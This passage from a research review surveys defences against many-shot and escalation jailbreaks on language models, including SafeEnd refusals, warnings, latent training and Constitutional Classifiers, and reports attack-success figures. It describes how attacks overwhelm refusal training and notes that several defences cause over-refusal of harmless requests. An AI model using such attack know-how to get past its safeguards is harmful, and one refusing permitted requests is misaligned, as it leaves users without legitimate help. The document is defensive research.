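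In this study, a defence learned from one character worked on 43 others and kept working as the number of examples rose to 32. However, the new characters changed only the topic, not the underlying method. When the researchers arranged the facts differently in the prompt, none of their defences worked reliably. A defence can therefore generalise across many topics and still depend on the prompt's layout.

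### Looking for a common weakness inside the model

If different attacks work by disturbing the same internal process, a developer could protect that process without collecting an example of every attack. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found some evidence of a shared process. They extracted a direction in a model's activations from one class of attack and used it to weaken attacks from other classes with very different content. However, one direction could weaken several kinds of attack without being the reason they all work.

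Latent adversarial training makes use of this idea. Instead of searching for harmful prompts, the developer searches for a small disturbance $\delta$ to the model's internal activations $h(x)$ that would make it comply, and trains the model to refuse anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, h(x) + \delta,\, y) \right]$$

The limit $\rho$ sets the maximum size of the disturbance. The method relies on the assumption that an unfamiliar attack will keep the activations within that limit. A hundred compliant examples might push them further than anything in training, since activations drift steadily as examples accumulate. If the limit is too large, the disturbed activations may resemble those of a harmless request, and training the model to refuse in that state could cause over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues point out that the repeated search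 for disturbances also makes training more complicated than ordinary consistency training.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a simpler approach using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. The researchers sorted 9,938 attack prompts by whether they had worked on Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the model so that successful attacks produced features like those of unsuccessful ones. Compliance fell from 46% to 7%. The researchers split the prompts at random into training and test sets, so the test attacks were new prompts from the same pool. The 7% figure therefore combines any attacks that closely resembled training prompts with any that did not.

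*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal in current models depends on one dominant feature, which attacks can suppress. It proposes training a model to develop several independent features for refusal, so that suppressing one leaves the others working. It found that the trained models did develop such features and that the attacks tested couldn't suppress them all at once. This training might not protect against many-shot pressure if that pressure makes compliance more likely through ordinary learning from examples, without specifically suppressing refusal.

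Internal defences don't depend on particular prompts, but they can still have weaknesses that an adaptive attacker will find. Peng and colleagues report that, within hours of its release, people publicly broke one of the best of these defences, which reroutes a model's harmful representations.

### Reasons and examples

McGuire's refutations gave readers a reason to reject an objection, which may have helped them reject others they had never heard. Most refusal training gives a model only examples of what to do. Training that includes the reason for a rule is the closest counterpart to refutation, and it might generalise better because the reason can apply to disguised requests that the examples don't cover.

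Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method of this kind, deliberative alignment, in 2024. The model first sees the text of its safety rules and writes out reasoning that applies them to a request. The developers then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning and the answer, so it learns to recall the rules. In principle, such a model can work out whether a rule covers a new situation instead of comparing the situation with past attacks.

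An experiment by Han and colleagues offers some related evidence. It used 104 safety facts, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and questions where the hazard was relevant but not mentioned. A frozen copy of the model received both the question and the fact, while the model in training received only the question. The test questions covered different areas of safety from the training questions, so remembering the training facts would not have been enough to answer them.

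Training the model on its own answers worked better than training on fixed answers for two of the three models and equally well for the third. The models had apparently learned to look for a relevant hazard, rather than learning only a list of facts. The drawback was small for two models, but Llama-3.1-8B's score on harmless questions from the same areas fell from 0.89 to 0.81. The experiment did not include attempts to mislead the models. It compared two ways of teaching the same facts, not facts taught with and without reasons.

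Before refusal training, reasoning did not protect against attacks. The adapting attacker succeeded on all 83 requests against Qwen3-8B, which reasoned before it answered, and on 95% against Qwen3-4B, which did not. Both models were then trained on fixed refusals, which for Qwen3-8B included written reasoning about why the request was dangerous. After this training, the attacker succeeded on 12.0% of requests against Qwen3-8B and 16.9% against Qwen3-4B. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the models also differ in size.

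This fits the mixed results of Zaremba and colleagues, who found that extra thinking time helped their reasoning models mainly when the rule to apply was clear.

In transcripts published by Han and colleagues, an untrained Qwen3-8B was asked what increases the risk of lung cancer. It recalled the relevant medical trial and identified the correct answer, but then gave the different answer that the prompt had attributed to a leading expert. After on-policy training, the model cited the same trial and gave the correct answer. The model already had the refutation it needed, and the training changed how much weight it gave to the misleading cue.

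Refusals that state reasons are not necessarily robust either. Irpan and colleagues noticed that Gemini explained its refusals more fully after activation training than after output training, yet disguised attacks succeeded far more often against the activation-trained version. To test whether reasons help, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on the same attacks, one with bare refusals and the other with refusals that explain the rule, and then test both on a kind of attack that neither was trained on. None of these experiments makes that comparison. For many-shot pressure, the new attack would also have to contain enough examples to overcome the copy trained on bare refusals.

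## Do warnings, sample refusals or filters at run time do better than training?

Some run-time defences do better than the training methods researchers have compared them with. On one small model, a single sample refusal at the end of the prompt cut many-shot success from 63.5% to about 4%, while the best training on hostile conversations cut it only to 25%. Filters that check prompts and replies have also stopped most attacks. But no published test compares these defences with training on many-shot attacks. That training worked about as well in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment on the same model. Run-time defences also protect only while they are switched on, because they don't change the model's weights.

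### Sample refusals and warnings around a long prompt

In 2024, Anil and colleagues at Anthropic tested two changes to the prompt on Claude 2.0. The first was a form of rehearsed refusal, in which they placed 20 harmful questions and Claude's recorded refusals before the many-shot prompt. The second was a forewarning. In a paragraph before the prompt, they told Claude that the coming question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that it should consider the intent carefully. They also added a one-line reminder after the final question.

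The sample refusals cut attack success from 61% to 54% when the prompt contained 205 examples of compliance, and the warnings cut it to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter prompts, down to eight examples.

This doesn't prove that warnings work better than sample refusals. The refusals appeared only at the start of the prompt, separated from the final question by the attack's 205 examples, while the warnings appeared at both the start and the end. The attack's examples also outnumbered the refusals ten to one. Anil and colleagues considered adding more refusals to match longer attacks, but thought it impractical for a defence to depend on the attack's length.

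The tests on Claude did not measure whether the warnings made it refuse harmless requests. The warnings said the question could be innocent, which may have limited such refusals. But in experiments by Kanaan and colleagues, Gemini completed far fewer genuine requests after a forewarning.

### One refusal after the request

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes SafeEnd, a defence that adds one sample refusal after the user's request. The sample is a short harmful question with a two-sentence refusal, and it stays the same for every model and attack. Chen and colleagues describe many-shot pressure as temporary fine-tuning, so they reasoned that if harmful examples act like training steps in one direction, a refusal should act like a step back.

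The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for two collections of harmful requests. "Escalation" is a conversation that works gradually towards the harmful request.

| Defence | HarmBench: many-shot | HarmBench: escalation | AdvBench: many-shot | AdvBench: escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 86.2 |
| Ten sample refusals | 55.0 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
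| One refusal at the start | 58.0 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 80.3 |
| One refusal in the middle | 42.5 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 63.0 |
| One refusal after the request | 4.2 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |

The position of the sample refusals mattered far more than their number. One refusal at the start stopped about a tenth of the many-shot attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and using ten added little. The effect was similar to that of the 20 refusals placed in front of Claude's prompt.

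The defence also worked on other models. The success rate of many-shot attacks fell from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from about 10% to between 4% and 5% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gain was smaller on the last two because they already refused most of the attacks.

The defence kept working as prompts got longer. Chen and colleagues tested it with 32 to 256 examples, and attack success never rose above 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen, 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash or 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3. Training on short attacks did not keep attack success flat like this in Claude 2.0. However, attack success rates can hide a slow decline in the defence, and Chen and colleagues did not report the NLL, so we can't tell whether the defence changed the slope or only raised the intercept by a large amount.

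### What SafeEnd costs

The measured side effects are very small. With the defence, Llama refused 9.2% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in XSTest, compared with 9.0% without it and 28.0% after MUSE, the training method that came closest to the defence in reducing successful attacks. Qwen's refusals on a second set of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. Llama's average score over seven tests of general ability and long-document reading fell from 33.9 to 33.6. The extra text added about a twentieth of a second to each answer.

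SafeEnd raised Llama's $d'$, a measure of how well it tells many-shot attacks from these harmless requests, from about 1.0 to 3.1. With MUSE, $d'$ was 1.3.

However, the harmless requests came without a long series of examples before them. Chen and colleagues did test long harmless documents, and scores fell by less than one point, but they did not test whether a model still learns a translation task from a hundred examples when a refusal follows the last word to translate. A defence that interrupts a harmful pattern just before the answer might also interrupt a useful one.

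### Doubts about the SafeEnd results

The paper reports its baselines inconsistently. In the main table, which covers 32-shot prompts, attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time against undefended Llama and 39.5% against undefended Qwen. But in the text on longer attacks, Llama's rate peaked at 63.5% at 64 shots, and Qwen's rose from 22.0% to 39.5% as the prompts lengthened. The main table may therefore show each model's worst result instead of its result at 32 shots. SafeEnd clearly helped in either case, but its benefit to Qwen at 32 shots could be 18 or 36 percentage points. The same doubt applies to the comparisons with MTSA and MUSE, which come from the same table.

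The explanation has a problem as well. Chen and colleagues write the total shift in the model's internal representation of the request $x$ as

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

where the harmful examples cause one term and the sample refusal causes the other. But Llama and Qwen process text in one direction only. Words that come after a request can't change how the model represented the request itself. The refusal must act on the reply, perhaps because it is the most recent example of what the assistant does.

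Recency would explain the steep change with position, and it would mean that the model has learned very little from the sample refusal except that a refusal came last. The experiment can't settle this because it leaves out two comparisons. One is a refusal placed after all the harmful examples but before the request, which would show whether the refusal has to come after the request or only near the end. The other is a harmless exchange in the final position, which would show whether the refusal matters or whether any interruption would have the same effect.

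With SafeEnd, the success rate of conversational attacks fell to exactly zero on all four models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o, against which escalation had succeeded every time on AdvBench. However, an automatic classifier judged the replies, and it would count a reply as a successful defence if the model responded to the sample exchange and ignored the user's request. The scores on ordinary tasks suggest that models usually did return to the user's question, but a human check of the replies would be useful.

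Nobody has reported how SafeEnd performs against attackers who know about it. Chen and colleagues included some attacks that adjust to the model's replies during a conversation, but they did not design any attack around the defence, and they leave "more adaptive adversaries" to future work. That test is more important because the sample refusal is fixed and public. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) surveys defences and describes sample refusals and safety reminders in general as vulnerable to adaptive attacks. One model that Han and colleagues trained refused every fixed attack but sometimes complied when the attacker could adapt.

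### Warnings written for each prompt

A fixed warning is the same whether or not the request is dangerous. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a separate guard model read each prompt and write a short safety assessment. If the guard judged the prompt clearly unsafe, the system refused at once. Otherwise, the protected model received the assessment followed by the prompt.

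They built a quick version, which adds about 28 tokens, and a slower one in which an AI agent gathers evidence before writing roughly 130 to 350 tokens. Against attacks that reuse a standard template, the quick version cut the success rate on Qwen3-Thinking from 82% to 20%, and the agent cut it to 7% when it used the better of two underlying models for this attack. Multi-turn attacks were harder to stop, succeeding every time without a defence, 69% of the time with the quick version, and about half the time with the agent.

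These figures combine outright blocking with warnings, so they don't show how much the warnings contributed. Xu and colleagues also report a case in which a tailored warning did harm. The quick guard wrongly labelled a disguised request as safe, and the protected model then praised the request and offered suggestions for it. A general caution can't cause this error because it doesn't label requests as safe. The experiments didn't include many-shot prompts or harmless requests. They also always placed the assessment before the user's text, where sample refusals had helped least.

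### Instructions that fade as the prompt grows

Many services already forewarn the model through safety instructions in the system prompt, which comes before anything the user types. *Constitutional adapters*, a September 2026 paper by Adam Lowet and Mark Kurzeja, tested how well such instructions work in a long context by placing up to 65,536 tokens of filler, taken from a 1908 book about horses, between the instructions and an attack. The instructions helped when there was no filler, but with enough filler they did more harm than good.

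Lowet and Kurzeja suspect that the model attends less to instructions the further back they are in the context. That would explain why the benefit disappears, but not why the instructed model ends up more vulnerable than the undefended one. Against the undefended model, the attack's success rate fell from 55% with no filler to 48% with 8,192 tokens of filler, then rose to 64% with 65,536.

Their alternative was to put the defence inside the model's computation, where it acts on every token and never gets further away. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents illustrating Anthropic's constitution, its published statement of the values it wants Claude to have. A control set of documents taught careful work, with no mention of values. They then trained a small add-on to the model's weights on each set and subtracted one from the other, to remove whatever the two had in common, such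 as style:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,(\Delta_{\text{constitution}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})$$

Here $W$ is a set of the model's original weights, each $\Delta$ is an add-on, and $\alpha$ is a setting that the operator can raise or lower while the model is running. Another version changes the model's activations instead of its weights. Both versions kept working as the filler grew. A much simpler method, which pushes every activation in a fixed direction associated with refusal, also kept working. This suggests that acting on every token mattered more for long prompts than the content of the training documents.

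Content mattered more in hostile conversations. Gradual escalation succeeded 99% of the time against undefended Qwen3.5-4B. A safety instruction reduced that rate by 3 percentage points, the fixed refusal direction by 8, and the weight add-on by 16 to 34, depending on the training run. Even with the best run, about two thirds of the attacks still succeeded.

The add-ons also caused over-refusal. The weight version raised refusals on XSTest from 5% to between 12% and 40%. Results on three other model families were similar but generally weaker and less consistent. The filler was an ordinary book, so the experiment shows resistance to a long stretch of intervening text, not to a long run of compliant examples.

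This method is a hybrid because it uses training to make an add-on that the operator can then remove. The training data contained no harmful requests or attacks. Lowet and Kurzeja first tried an approach closer to inoculation, training on failed and successful attacks, and found that it generalised poorly to new attacks.

### Filters around the model

A filter checks the prompt, the reply or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calls this detection, as opposed to mitigation, which steers the model towards a safe reply.

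*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters for Claude. The researchers started with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had a model without safety training write questions and answers of each kind. They then translated and reworded these, disguised them with known attack methods, and generated new attacks, including long ones. Finally, they fine-tuned one language model to judge prompts and another to judge replies.

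The reply filter gives a verdict after every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y,\, p_t)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p_t$ is the filter's estimate after $t$ tokens. The sum penalises estimates far from the right answer, and the other term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the filter good at predicting text.

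This design suits many-shot pressure well because the reply filter's only input is the model's answer. A hundred examples of compliance may lead the model to answer, but they don't make the answer less harmful. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot prompts among the attacks that the reply filter mitigates.

They tested an early version by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that draws detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on serious attempts. None of their reports drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on all ten target questions, and the most successful reports did not use many-shot prompting. But this version would have refused 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for practical use.

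A later version of the filter raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to under 5%, even though the disguises they used were left out of the training data. This is a form of umbrella protection, though the filter provides it rather than the model.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers of defence on a sample of prompts from the competition:

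| Protection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and prompt filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Safety training made little difference to these prompts, and the filters stopped nearly everything that remained. The starting figure is low because many participants had altered the questions so much that even a full answer revealed little.

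### Newer filters that read the whole exchange

A filter that sees only the reply may lack the context needed to understand it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the prompt filter with one that reads the prompt and reply together. To reduce compute, they then had a filter that uses little of it check every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. In the final version, the first filter is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations the model has already computed.

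Teams of paid attackers tested each version. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
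| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then expensive filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is large and the refusal rates are very low, but the gain in robustness is less certain. There were so few vulnerabilities that the difference between 13 in 695,000 attempts and 1 in 198,000 could be due to chance. The guarded models and some of the target questions also changed between tests.

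Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two ordinary filters, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues don't give results by number of shots. The newer design might handle many-shot prompts better, because a filter that reads the examples can treat them as signs of an attack. But it is also exposed to those examples, while the older reply filter was isolated from them. The probe uses the protected model's activations, and Chen and colleagues found that harmful examples push these towards the region for harmless requests. If that affected the probe, suspicious exchanges might never reach the filter that uses more computation. The tests comparing probes with other filters cut each conversation to 20,000 tokens, which fits about 160 shots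 of the length Ackerman and Panickssery used, so longer attacks need separate tests.

Filters protect a service without changing the model behind it, which is just as likely to give in after 200 examples as it was before. Anyone who can run the model without the filters avoids that protection. These filters also cover only information about weapons, so they probably wouldn't block the insults that many-shot prompts got Llama to produce.

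### Reminders compared with lasting resistance

In the human experiments, days or weeks could pass between the defence and the attack, and nobody reminded people of the refutation as they read the attack. Inoculation is meant to work in that situation, when a person meets an argument alone and has to resist it from memory. A warning before and after a prompt, or a sample refusal just before the answer, instead gives the model outside help at the moment of pressure.

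SafeEnd's results by position roughly measure how quickly such a reminder wears off. With nothing between the sample refusal and the reply, 4.2% of attacks on Llama succeeded. With about 16 harmful examples and the request in between, 42.5% succeeded, and with all 32 examples and the request, 58.0% did, which is close to the rate with no defence. The reminder weakens with distance in the prompt as a person's memory of a refutation fades with time, but much faster. The comparison between positions is rough, because only the closest refusal came after the request.

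This hardly matters for a company that runs its own model, since it can add the reminder to every prompt. It matters more for models that anyone can download. Whoever runs one decides whether to include the reminder or the filter, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights.

Training and reminders might also strengthen each other, as training and the credibility question did in the experiments by Kanaan and colleagues. Researchers could test this for many-shot pressure by adding SafeEnd to a model trained on many-shot attacks, then removing it to see how much resistance remained.
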